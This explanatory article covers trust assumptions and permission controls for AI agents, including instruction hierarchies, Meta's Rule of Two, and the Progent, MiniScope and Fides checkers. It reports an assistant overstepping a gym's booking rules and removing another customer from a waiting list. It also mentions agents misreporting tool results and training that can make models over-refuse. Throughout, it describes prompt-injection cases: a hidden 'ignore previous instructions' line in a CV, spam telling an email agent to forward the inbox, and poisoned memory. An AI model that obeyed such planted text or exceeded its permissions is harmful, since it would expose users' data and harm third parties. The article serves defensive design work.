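# How Explicit Trust Assumptions Shape Autonomy, Verification and Permissions for AI Agents

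## What a trust assumption is and what it decides

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), chooses a series of steps towards a goal and has other software carry them out. While a chatbot returns text for a person to read, an agent can search a mailbox, edit files, pay an invoice or start further agents, often taking many steps in a row with nobody watching. Whoever deploys an agent must decide how much of this to allow, and that decision depends on their beliefs about the model, the text it will read, the people who supervise it and the technical barriers around it. A trust assumption is a statement, about a component, a person or a source, that a design relies on without checking it each time.

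The model at the centre of an agent produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request, such as to send an email or run a command, that software outside the model carries out or refuses. Many of the controls on agents apply between the request and its execution. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The word has an older and wider meaning in access control. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a principal as any entity to which a computer system grants authorisations, and in that sense an agent with its own login is a principal too.

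Agents read a lot of text that their principals did not write, which exposes them to prompt injection, where an outsider plants instructions in that text for the agent to follow. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has an LLM score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides an instruction in the CV for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text, from which it predicts the next piece of text. Programmers learned to prevent a similar attack on databases, SQL injection, by using queries that keep a user's input in a separate slot, where the database never executes it. LLMs have no such slot, and David C thinks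 it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the same way. If the model can call tools, an attacker could at worst do anything that direct access to those tools would allow.

### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers call a component trusted if the design fails when the component fails, whereas in everyday speech trusting something means thinking well of it. They call a component trustworthy if there is evidence that it will not fail. A component can be one without being the other.

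The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes an invented case. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To keep the work moving, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews these permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and through it gains all the agent's rights, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. The logs record these actions under the agent's own identity, so they look legitimate and are detected late. By configuring the agent this way, the organisation in effect trusted a minor tool as much as its finance department, although nobody had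 decided to do so or had evidence that the tool was trustworthy.

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts whose failure could break its security rules. Which parts belong to it depends on the rule. Suppose a shop lets an agent read customers' emails and issue refunds, while a separate short program refuses any refund above $50. For the rule "no refund above $50", the trusted computing base consists of that program, the operating system it runs on and whatever holds the payment keys. The model is not part of it, because the rule holds however badly the model misreads an email. If the rule is instead "refunds go only to customers whose goods arrived broken", no short program can check it. The model has to judge whether each refund qualifies, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

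Engineers try to keep this base small so that people can examine all of it. In 2009 researchers published a mathematical proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. Trusted software rarely has such strong evidence behind it, and even this evidence depends on the proof being correct. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model, which has billions of learned parameters and no full specification of correct behaviour. A design that puts the model inside the trusted computing base therefore relies on weaker evidence, mostly tests and past behaviour.

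### Autonomy, verification and permission

A designer can respond to a trust assumption, or to doubts about one, by setting an agent's autonomy, verification and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent may go before a person or another system must decide. Verification is any check of the agent's action or result, before or after it takes effect. Permissions are what the surrounding system lets the agent read, change or send, whatever the agent decides. A sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine the effects of what runs inside it, restricts permissions for everything in it at once. In the refund shop, the agent has autonomy to close cases alone, an employee verifies its work by looking through yesterday's refunds, and the $50 ceiling limits its permissions.

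Restricted permissions, frequent checks and evidence about the model can partly substitute for one another. An agent that can only read copies of files in a sandbox may run all night unsupervised, while one that can delete the originals needs frequent checks or very good evidence about the model. But each substitution requires trust in something else, such as the sandbox's ability to contain the agent or the checker's attention.

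An incident from August 2026 shows how the settings differ in practice. ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took up the case the next day as an example of goal misalignment, where an agent completes its task in a way nobody intended. A tighter permission in the booking system, preventing one customer's assistant from changing another customer's entry, would have stopped the removal whatever the model's reasoning. Pausing for the user's approval would also have stopped it, provided the user read the request. A check afterwards would have found the change, but the agent could not reverse it.

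### Ideas inherited from computer security

Engineers faced versions of these problems decades before LLMs. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles include least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. An account that makes backups needs no right to install software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. If it had been able to write only where patches go, it could not have changed the logs, however the model interpreted the request.

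The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to a backup program, which does the same thing every night. People give agents goals without spelling out the steps, so nobody can list in advance exactly which files and services the agent will need. Designers who want the agent to be useful tend to grant it too much access.

Least privilege also leaves open what happens when a program legitimately needs wide access and someone else directs how it uses that access. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" of such a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so the operators had given it the right to write to files there. The company's billing records were in SYSX too.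 One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had the right to write to that file and let it proceed, and the billing information was lost.

No component had malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who had installed it, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using for each file. Hardy finds problems with each of the obvious fixes. If the compiler refused every file in SYSX, it would block users with a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added another. The engineers did add a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's statement of when a program may open a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators.

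He recommended using capabilities instead. Under ambient authority, a program only has to name a file, and the system checks whether that program may access it, for example by using an access control list, which records the principals authorised to use each object. A capability, as Saltzer and Schroeder define it, is an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to the object it names. In a capability system, the user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user without a ticket for the billing file could not give it one. Capabilities also suit delegation, because a holder can pass on a narrower ticket than its own, such as one that only allows reading. Delegating only part of one's authority in this way is called attenuation.

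An agent logged in to its user's account has ambient authority over everything in the account, and any stranger who can email it is in the position of the Tymshare customer. David C therefore describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler kept statistics and debugging output apart in its code, and lacked only a way to tell the operating system which authority went with which. An LLM that holds two capabilities may use the wrong one after reading a planted sentence, so capabilities alone do not solve the problem. Some of them have to be unavailable while the LLM handles outside text. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An agent reading emails from strangers would then have no tools that a stranger may not use, which is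 safe but rules out much of what people want an email agent to do.

Zero trust is a response to the habit of treating anything already inside a network as safe. It requires proof of identity and authorisation for each request, regardless of where the request comes from or whether an earlier check succeeded. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a support agent looks up customers' accounts using authorisation decisions that the system made at start-up and stored. An attacker who takes over a third-party scheduling component can exploit those stale decisions to reach account-management functions. Fresh authorisation for each request would have given the system a chance to refuse. Zero trust still requires trust in whichever component issues the identities and makes the authorisation decisions, because everything else depends on it. Credential checks also don't reveal that an agent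 is following a planted instruction, since the agent's credentials are still valid.

### What a check is worth

Checks cost money and delay, and an agent whose every step needs approval saves its principal little work. A simple calculation gives the basic trade-off. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, H the loss if it is, r the share of harmful actions that a check catches, and c the cost of making the check. Without the check, the average loss per action is p·H. The check lowers this by r·p·H, and so it is worth making when

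r·p·H > c.

Suppose p = 0.001, H = $10,000 and c = $2. Without a check, the average loss is $10 per action. The check costs $2 and saves an average of $9 if r = 0.9 but only $1 if r = 0.1, so it is worth making only when r is above 0.2.

A check's false-negative rate, 1 − r, is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and the cost c should include the time these blocks waste. If the check blocks 2% of harmless actions and each block wastes $20 of someone's time, c rises from $2 to about $2.40.

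If r is wrong, the check may be worthless even when everything else in the formula is right. Researchers have measured r for people who approve agents' commands, but a designer who supposes that a reviewer will notice trouble has made a trust assumption about that reviewer. The value of r also falls as the number of checks grows, because people pay less attention when they must approve many requests, a decline called approval fatigue. Suppose the agent above takes 1,000 actions a day, of which one on average is harmful. If a reviewer must approve all of them and catches only a tenth of the harmful ones, the company spends $2,000 a day to save $1,000. Now suppose the reviewer sees only the 50 riskiest actions, which include half of the harmful ones, and r returns to 0.9. Then p within that group is 0.01, and each $2 check saves $90 on average.

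This is a reason to sort actions before deciding which need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying them by impact, likelihood and reversibility. These correspond fairly closely to the terms of the formula, since impact is H, likelihood is p, and an action that someone can undo has a smaller H. They add that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. An agent that made this decision would be setting its own autonomy.

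The formula treats p as a fixed property of the work, like the failure rate of a machine part. But an attacker chooses when to strike and targets whatever the check handles worst, so a rate measured on ordinary days is a poor guide to how the check will perform during an attack. An attacker can also retry. If a filter stops 90% of attempts, each independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. David C also warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He sees some use in the retries, since a run of failed tool calls may reveal the attack early if someone is monitoring them.

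A second check helps only if it catches harmful actions that the first one misses. Two checks that each catch 90% of harmful actions let 1% through if their failures are independent, but 10% if they both miss the same actions. Designers can easily create this overlap by accident, for example by having a human reviewer read only the agent's own summary of what it did. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with the system logs. Under the formula, even an independent second check may cost more than it saves. With the numbers above, the first check leaves an average loss of $1 per action, and a second check costing $2 could save only 90 cents of that.

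Nobody can supply a credible H for some losses, such as a death, the publication of patients' records or the deletion of the only audit trail. For these, designers can set a mandatory condition that must hold before an action is allowed, however well the action scores elsewhere. For example, the agencies propose that the system hold any request to delete audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. Such a condition still relies on whoever or whatever enforces it. David C concludes that if the remaining risk is more than a system's security can tolerate, the task may not be a good use for an LLM.

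## Untrusted text: OpenAI's order of instructions and Meta's Rule of Two

An email agent must read mail from strangers to be of much use, but any of those messages can contain a planted instruction. OpenAI trains its models to rank the sources of the text they receive, so that an instruction inside an email has no authority of its own. Meta assumes that some planted instructions will get past any such training, so its Rule of Two restricts which powers an agent may hold at the same time. This reduces the damage a successful instruction can do.

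### OpenAI's chain of command

Researchers call a ranking of instructions by authority an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI calls its own the chain of command and describes it in the *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The chain of command has five levels of authority and a category for text with no authority.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Who can override it |
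|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec's own fixed rules | Nobody in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | OpenAI only |
| Developer | The company or person building on the model, or the Spec's defaults at this level | OpenAI; developers can change the defaults |
| User | The person using the product, or the Spec's defaults at this level | OpenAI and developers; users can change the defaults |
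| Guideline | The Spec's weakest defaults | Developers and users, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool outputs, quoted text, files, images and the model's own earlier messages | Counts as information only |

Until September 2025 the top two levels had equal authority. OpenAI then renamed the highest level from Platform to Root and placed it above System, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new edition of the Spec, organised around five values. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compares the two editions and finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. One revision concerns agents. The principle that a model should limit and report its side effects moved from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. This may change little in practice, since users could already authorise particular side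 effects.

To apply the ranking under the Spec, the model first gathers every candidate instruction from the Spec and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It gives each instruction the authority of the section or message that contains it. It then discards any instruction that conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher-ranked one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. Text without authority is excluded from the candidates unless someone with authority has allowed it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has a model check whether comments are spam, and a comment advertising a cryptocurrency includes a note telling language models that it is definitely not spam. The model should treat the note as part of the comment and still classify the comment as spam.

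The application, not the model, labels each message as coming from a developer, a user or a tool, so an attacker who writes a web page can't make it arrive as a developer message. But no software outside the model forces the model to treat messages according to their labels. The model learned to do this from examples, so it is part of the trusted computing base for any rule that depends on this behaviour.

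The ranking is harder to apply when a user wants the agent to obey a document. A programmer who asks for a new feature expects a coding agent to follow the project's README file, even though the model receives the file as tool output. Since October 2025, OpenAI has therefore let relevant tool outputs carry implicit authority when this matches what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The model should ignore instructions clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently. OpenAI also says that an instruction file in the working directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and that a random web page deserves none.

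Ranking the sources cannot settle every such case. In OpenAI's example, a user tells the agent to carry out the security procedures on a company wiki page. An attacker has edited the page to add instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The user did delegate authority to that page, so the ranking gives the agent no reason to refuse. The agent has to recognize that an IT department is very unlikely to ask for this, and check with the user before continuing.

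Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models distinguishes instructions from information in much the same way. Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users can give instructions, and Claude should generally trust them in that order. Documents, search results and tool outputs count as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but not obey them directly. The order is not strict, since users keep some protections that operators cannot remove. Mowshowitz sees a broader difference in style, with OpenAI writing rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue.

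This approach is attractive because it doesn't restrict the agent, which can still read any email, search the whole mailbox and send replies unattended. But this also means that if the model misjudges one message, the sender can use all of those abilities.

### How well models keep to the order

OpenAI acknowledged in both editions that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) measured how far 32 configurations of models from several companies follow such a ranking. The three work for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems. They wrote 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions and ran each one five times per model. In 499 of them, the user's request conflicts with the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In the other 1,824, the user makes a harmless request, such as asking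 for a summary of recent emails, and a tool returns text containing a planted instruction. A model passes if it keeps to the higher-ranking requirement.

On average, the models passed 84.6% of the tests against users and 69.6% of those with planted text. The table gives results for six of the models, with separate columns for two kinds of planted instruction. One kind is meant to make the model reveal or transmit information, and the other is meant to change the language or layout of its answer.

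| Model | Conflict with user | Planted text, all kinds | Planted text: disclosure | Planted text: format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.3% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 46.7% | 52.8% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% | 90.8% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% | 49.2% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
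| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 80.3% | 49.8% |

The choice of model evidently matters a great deal, and a model's good record against disobedient users is only weak evidence that it will resist planted text. Grok 4.20 did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6 in the first column and far worse in the second. GPT 5.4 dates from March 2026, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

The overall averages also count a reply in the wrong language as heavily as a leaked record. Models resisted 94.0% of the planted instructions to close other customers' support tickets, 86.8% of those to reveal the details of another ticket, and only 45.4% of those to misreport what a tool had returned. Someone deciding what an agent may access should therefore look at the figures for the relevant kind of harm. Even at 86.8%, about one in eight attempts to obtain another customer's details succeeded.

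A warning in the system prompt helps some models and has almost no downside. Without one, the average pass rate on tests with planted text was 63.4%. It rose to 69.3% with a brief note that tool outputs are untrusted, and to 76.2% with a detailed explanation of prompt injection. Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5%.

Further training can also help models rank instructions by source. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe a set of training tasks that OpenAI built for this purpose. Such training is difficult because a model can learn to refuse too much instead of learning to rank its sources, and may fail a task only because it cannot follow the instruction at all. The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on the tasks while generating new attacks against it. Its average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, with little loss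 of general ability. The training may still have gaps. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that existing training sets lack conflicts between two goals, as opposed to conflicts that involve a constraint, and that current models handle goal conflicts poorly.

These results cover only the attacks that the researchers wrote. McCauley and colleagues generated theirs from templates, so Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score applies only to a fixed list of attacks. Published injection defences have proved unreliable in adaptive tests, where attackers revise their wording until something works.

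### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year, treats prompt injection as an unsolved weakness of all LLMs. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
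- [C] it can change state, meaning alter something outside itself, or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in one session should be supervised, through a person's approval or some other reliable check, rather than act autonomously. A new session begins when the agent restarts with an empty context window, which is the text the model takes into account.

Meta took the name from a similar policy for the Chromium browser project and much of the idea from Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about LLM security. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) had warned that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta widened this list by including sensitive systems in property B even if they contain no secrets, and by including changes that send nothing out,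 such as deleting a file, in property C.

The Rule of Two is based on the reasoning that the worst attacks need all three properties in sequence. Hostile text has to reach the model, the model has to reach something valuable, and the result has to take effect somewhere. Removing any one of the three stops the attack, even if the model would follow the planted instruction. In the notation p·H for average loss, training in the chain of command lowers p, the chance that a planted instruction works, while the Rule of Two lowers H, the loss if it does. A company can do both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, lists instruction hierarchies among the available defences but advises against relying on detection alone. It recommends keeping limits on tools and actions outside the agent's reasoning, where text the agent reads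 cannot change them.

### Three versions of Email-Bot

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, searches the existing inbox for context and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam message instructing the bot to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Without restrictions, the bot can carry out the attack because it reads the spam, can search the inbox and can send a new email.

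In the BC version, the bot keeps its access to the inbox and its power to send, but it processes mail only from trustworthy senders such as close friends. The user loses summaries of everything else, including the first message from a new customer. The filter also has to cover old mail, because the inbox already holds years of messages from strangers. If an attacker takes over a friend's account, a planted message passes the filter, and the bot could again read the user's private mail and send it to the attacker.

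Meta's AC version handles untrusted mail and can send messages, but it has no access to sensitive data or systems. Meta gives the example of a test environment for training, where there would be no sensitive data for the attack to steal. But without the user's inbox, the bot can't answer from earlier correspondence, which is the main purpose of the product. The AC version would suit a narrower service, such as one that replies to public enquiries from a published price list.

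With AB, the bot can read and search everything, but it may send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. This comes closest to what most people want from an email assistant, and the drawback is mostly the time it takes. If the bot drafts 30 replies a day and the user spends 20 seconds checking each, that takes ten minutes. Using a list of trusted recipients is faster but provides less protection. It stops the bot from sending the inbox to a stranger, but Meta also mentions attacks that send phishing messages to the victim's friends, who are presumably on the list.

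An AB agent must also be unable to communicate in less obvious ways, such as by opening a link. In one case in OpenAI's Spec, a user asks about a tax credit and gives the model a social security number. A web page then recommends checking eligibility at a URL that includes the user's number, so opening the link would disclose it. Meta's travel assistant, another AB example, therefore visits only URLs returned by trusted sources, not ones it has put together itself. It also asks a person before it books or pays for anything.

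A BC design can create extra work for a company, as Meta's hypothetical coding agent shows. The agent changes production systems quickly and with little human involvement, so Meta keeps untrusted text away from it by filtering every data source by author. The filter will block some harmless material, and people have to review those cases and release what the agent needs.

### Changing configuration during a session

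A task may need different properties at different times, and Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session in some cases. In its example, an agent begins in AC, with access to the internet but nothing private. It then gains B through a one-way switch that disables communication when the agent starts using internal systems.

After the switch the agent is in AB. It still has property A, because the web pages it read remain in its context window and an instruction planted in them can take effect later. The agent must therefore lose its external connection before it gains access to anything private. It also cannot regain that connection in the same session, because the private data is now in the context window too. An agent could, for example, research a competitor's prices online, then read the company's own prices and show an employee the comparison. Under the full definition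 of C, it could not then update the price list by itself. Software outside the model has to operate the switch, since a model under an attacker's influence might leave the connection open.

The rule's use of sessions assumes that a fresh context window removes hostile text, but many agents keep a memory between sessions. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that opens each time the memory loads. Suppose Email-Bot reads spam on Monday in AB and saves a planted sentence as one of the user's preferences. On Tuesday it starts a new session in BC, where it may send mail freely because it reads only messages from friends. Loading its memory brings back the planted sentence, so the session has all three properties even though the rule allows both configurations. A careful designer would treat writing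 to memory as a change of state, or treat anything saved during an A session as untrusted input later. The second option requires the system to record where each piece of text came from, which is the purpose of labels that track untrusted data.

### What the rule leaves open

Meta's diagram originally marked the combination of A (reading untrusted text) and C (changing things) as safe. Willison (2025), who had inspired the framework, objected in *New prompt injection papers* that an agent with both abilities may do harm even without private data. For example, Meta's research assistant fills in forms and sends large numbers of requests to arbitrary addresses, so a planted instruction could make it post spam. Willison added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta has since changed the diagram and presents the rule as a minimum bar.

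Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a sensitive system. If the term covers every system where a change could hurt somebody, any agent that can do such harm has property B by definition, and an agent with only A and C is safe. But the designer then has to know in advance which systems those are, and a public web form may look harmless even though an agent could do harm by submitting it 10,000 times.

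Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of injection, and it lists many problems the rule doesn't cover. Agents also make mistakes without any attacker. An assistant removed another customer from an Australian gym's waiting list without any planted text, and an agent in the BC configuration could have done the same. Agents in any configuration can still have excessive permissions, so Meta also asks developers to apply least privilege.

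The Rule of Two also doesn't prevent an agent from giving the user false answers. An AB agent cannot send the inbox to a stranger, but a planted sentence can make it report that a forged invoice is genuine, and the user then pays it. Misreporting what a tool had returned was also among the behaviors that models resisted least in McCauley and colleagues' tests.

Meta also warns that a user may confirm a request without checking it, which leaves an agent with all three properties effectively unsupervised. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that approvals people click through can create an illusion of oversight.

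Sources disagree about how much the rule limits agents' usefulness. Meta admits that it fits some sought-after uses poorly, such as background processes where stopping for a person is disruptive or ineffective. McKerchar argues that agents need all three properties to do what practitioners want, which is to read their data, understand outside context and act. He also says that pilot projects have failed because companies restricted their agents too much. The Frontier Model Forum's brief suggests that the restriction may suit higher-risk uses and leaves deployers to weigh it against usability.

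The size of the threat also affects that choice. McKerchar describes the best-known attacks as mostly research demonstrations, but he cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. Deployers who wait for a major theft before restricting their agents risk being the first victims.

Meta is researching whether oversight agents could supervise in cases that need all three properties and cannot wait for a person. That design's safety would again depend on a model's judgement about text that an attacker may have written.

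## Permission rules enforced outside the model: Progent, MiniScope and Fides

Progent, MiniScope and Fides each use a small program that only compares each tool call with a set of rules. Unlike an oversight agent, the program doesn't interpret text, so planted text cannot mislead it. All three systems assume that the agent's model may be wrong or under an attacker's control at any moment, but that the checking program and its rules are sound. The check is deterministic, meaning that the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer.

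### Three rules for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an agent read its accounts mailbox and pay the invoices it finds there. An administrator sets three rules, and the checker blocks everything else except reading the mailbox:

1. The agent may pay only bank accounts on the company's list of approved suppliers.
2. No single payment may exceed $5,000.
3. The agent may send email only to addresses inside the company.

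An email arrives with a planted instruction to pay $3,200 to an unknown account. The agent follows the instruction and requests the payment. The account isn't on the list, so the checker blocks the call no matter how well the attacker worded the email.

A week later, an approved supplier uses a new invoice number to bill the company $4,800 for a delivery it has already paid for. This time the checker allows the payment, because the account is on the list and the amount is below the ceiling. Ten such invoices would all pass, because the checker applies each rule to one call at a time. A fourth rule could require an unpaid purchase order for the same amount. This would stop the duplicates, but it would also block payment of the electricity bill and anything else that nobody had formally ordered.

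### Progent: rules for every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a language for writing permission rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a particular tool when the arguments meet a condition, such as an amount below a limit or a recipient on a list. The checker tests each call against the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. By default, the agent then receives an error message with the reason, so it can continue with the rest of its task.

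Fixed rules suit the invoice agent, which does the same job every day, but a general assistant needs different permissions for each request. Progent therefore has an LLM write rules from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the LLM proposes rules that allow reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the LLM proposes limiting messages to that name.

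Any text the agent reads along the way could contain a planted instruction meant to loosen the rules. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the old rules already allowed every call the new ones allow. Any other change is an expansion and requires approval. In the example, adding Slack is an expansion, while limiting the recipient is not. If a planted instruction persuades the LLM to add a rule for emailing the inbox to a stranger, the solver detects an expansion here too. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink.

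This guarantee is only as good as the rules people approve. If a user approves payments to any account, planted text could lead the LLM to narrow the rule so that it allows payments only to the attacker's account. That change would take effect automatically, because the original rule already allowed those payments.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks with instructions planted in the data. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, acted as the agent and also wrote the rules. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. The researchers report that agents with Progent completed about as many tasks as those without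 it.

In these runs the system approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore gave no protection, and the 1.0% depended on how well the LLM wrote the rules. Without updates, the first set of rules reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. With a reviewer who knew to refuse unrestricted payments and malicious addresses, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few requests to consider.

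Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs, as the supplier's duplicate invoice does. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to choose a different hotel, because the task allows booking either one. Progent also has fewer attacks to stop when the model is stronger. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% succeeded with it.

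After each tool call, an LLM decides whether the rules might need to change. It decides without seeing the call's result, so planted text cannot influence the decision. If the answer is yes, another LLM request produces the new rules. Shi and colleagues don't report how much time or money this takes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such systems by wrongly blocked calls, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

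Even sound rules apply only to tool calls that reach the checker. Progent can run as a proxy, a separate program between an existing agent and its tools, so the deployer doesn't have to change the agent's code. But calls to tools built into the agent may bypass the proxy. To cover those tools, the deployer has to add Progent to the agent's code, which takes a few lines.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of permissions

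Many online services already divide access into permissions called scopes. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for giving an application limited access to an account, one scope might let the application read a calendar and another might let it edit the calendar too. MiniScope (Zhu et al., 2025) derives a hierarchy from these scopes, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. It computes a minimal set of permissions for the agent's plan and asks the user to approve those permissions.

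The hierarchy follows from which scopes contain others. Permission to edit a calendar includes permission to read it, so the editing scope ranks above the reading scope, and an agent that only needs to look up appointments should get the lower one. But neither calendar scope contains the scope for sending email, so those have no order between them. Mathematicians call this a partial order. When several sets of scopes would be enough for a plan, MiniScope gives each scope a cost and uses integer programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose between them. In its simplest form, such a program looks for the set S that minimises

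Σ c(s), summed over the scopes s in S,

among all the sets that permit every call in the plan.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether this problem has only one solution. Suppose an agent must read one document, and the service offers two suitable scopes. One lets the agent read every file but change none, and the other lets it read and change only files the user selects. The first exposes more data, while the second allows more damage to the selected file. Neither scope contains the other, so the hierarchy does not rank them. The choice depends on the costs assigned to them, and whoever sets those costs is judging which risk is worse. If the costs are equal, the program's choice is arbitrary.

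MiniScope also relies on services to offer narrow enough scopes. If the company's bank has a single scope for all payments, the invoice agent needs that scope to pay genuine invoices, and the same scope would allow the payment to the unknown account. MiniScope could still keep the agent out of the payroll system, but the company would need something like Progent to enforce its list of suppliers.

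### Fides: labels that follow the data

Progent's checker examines a call's tool and arguments but not where the arguments came from. Microsoft's Fides tracks this using information-flow control, a method that attaches labels to data and restricts what the labelled data may influence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label can list who may read it. Data combined from two sources keeps the restrictions of both. For example, if Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

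Once a simple agent with these labels has read one untrusted email, everything its model writes also counts as untrusted, and the checker blocks any further consequential action. The Rule of Two similarly restricts an agent for a whole session. Fides reduces the problem by hiding untrusted text from the main model. It stores the text in a variable, a named slot in memory, and gives the model only the name. The model can still pass this name to a tool, for example to forward an email without reading it.

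When the task requires understanding the text, the main model can call a second, quarantined LLM that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable. Fides can restrict the answer to yes or no, so the main model can safely read it. For example, if the quarantined LLM answers yes to whether an email requests a meeting, the main model can create the calendar entry without reading the email. An instruction planted in the email can still make the answer wrong, but it can't reach the main model.

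The checker then applies policies to the labels. One basic policy allows a consequential call only if the model decided on it in a trusted context, and another allows information to be sent only to people permitted to read it. On AgentDojo, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an unprotected GPT-4o agent and none against Fides, after the researchers corrected the benchmark's misjudged cases by hand. When Fides ran without the policies, 21 succeeded.

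However, the labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted whenever any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company doesn't know which fields attackers will use, and an instruction planted in a field wrongly marked as trusted would reach the main model.

The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. OpenAI's o1 is a model trained to reason at length before answering.

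| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unprotected | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o, simple agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
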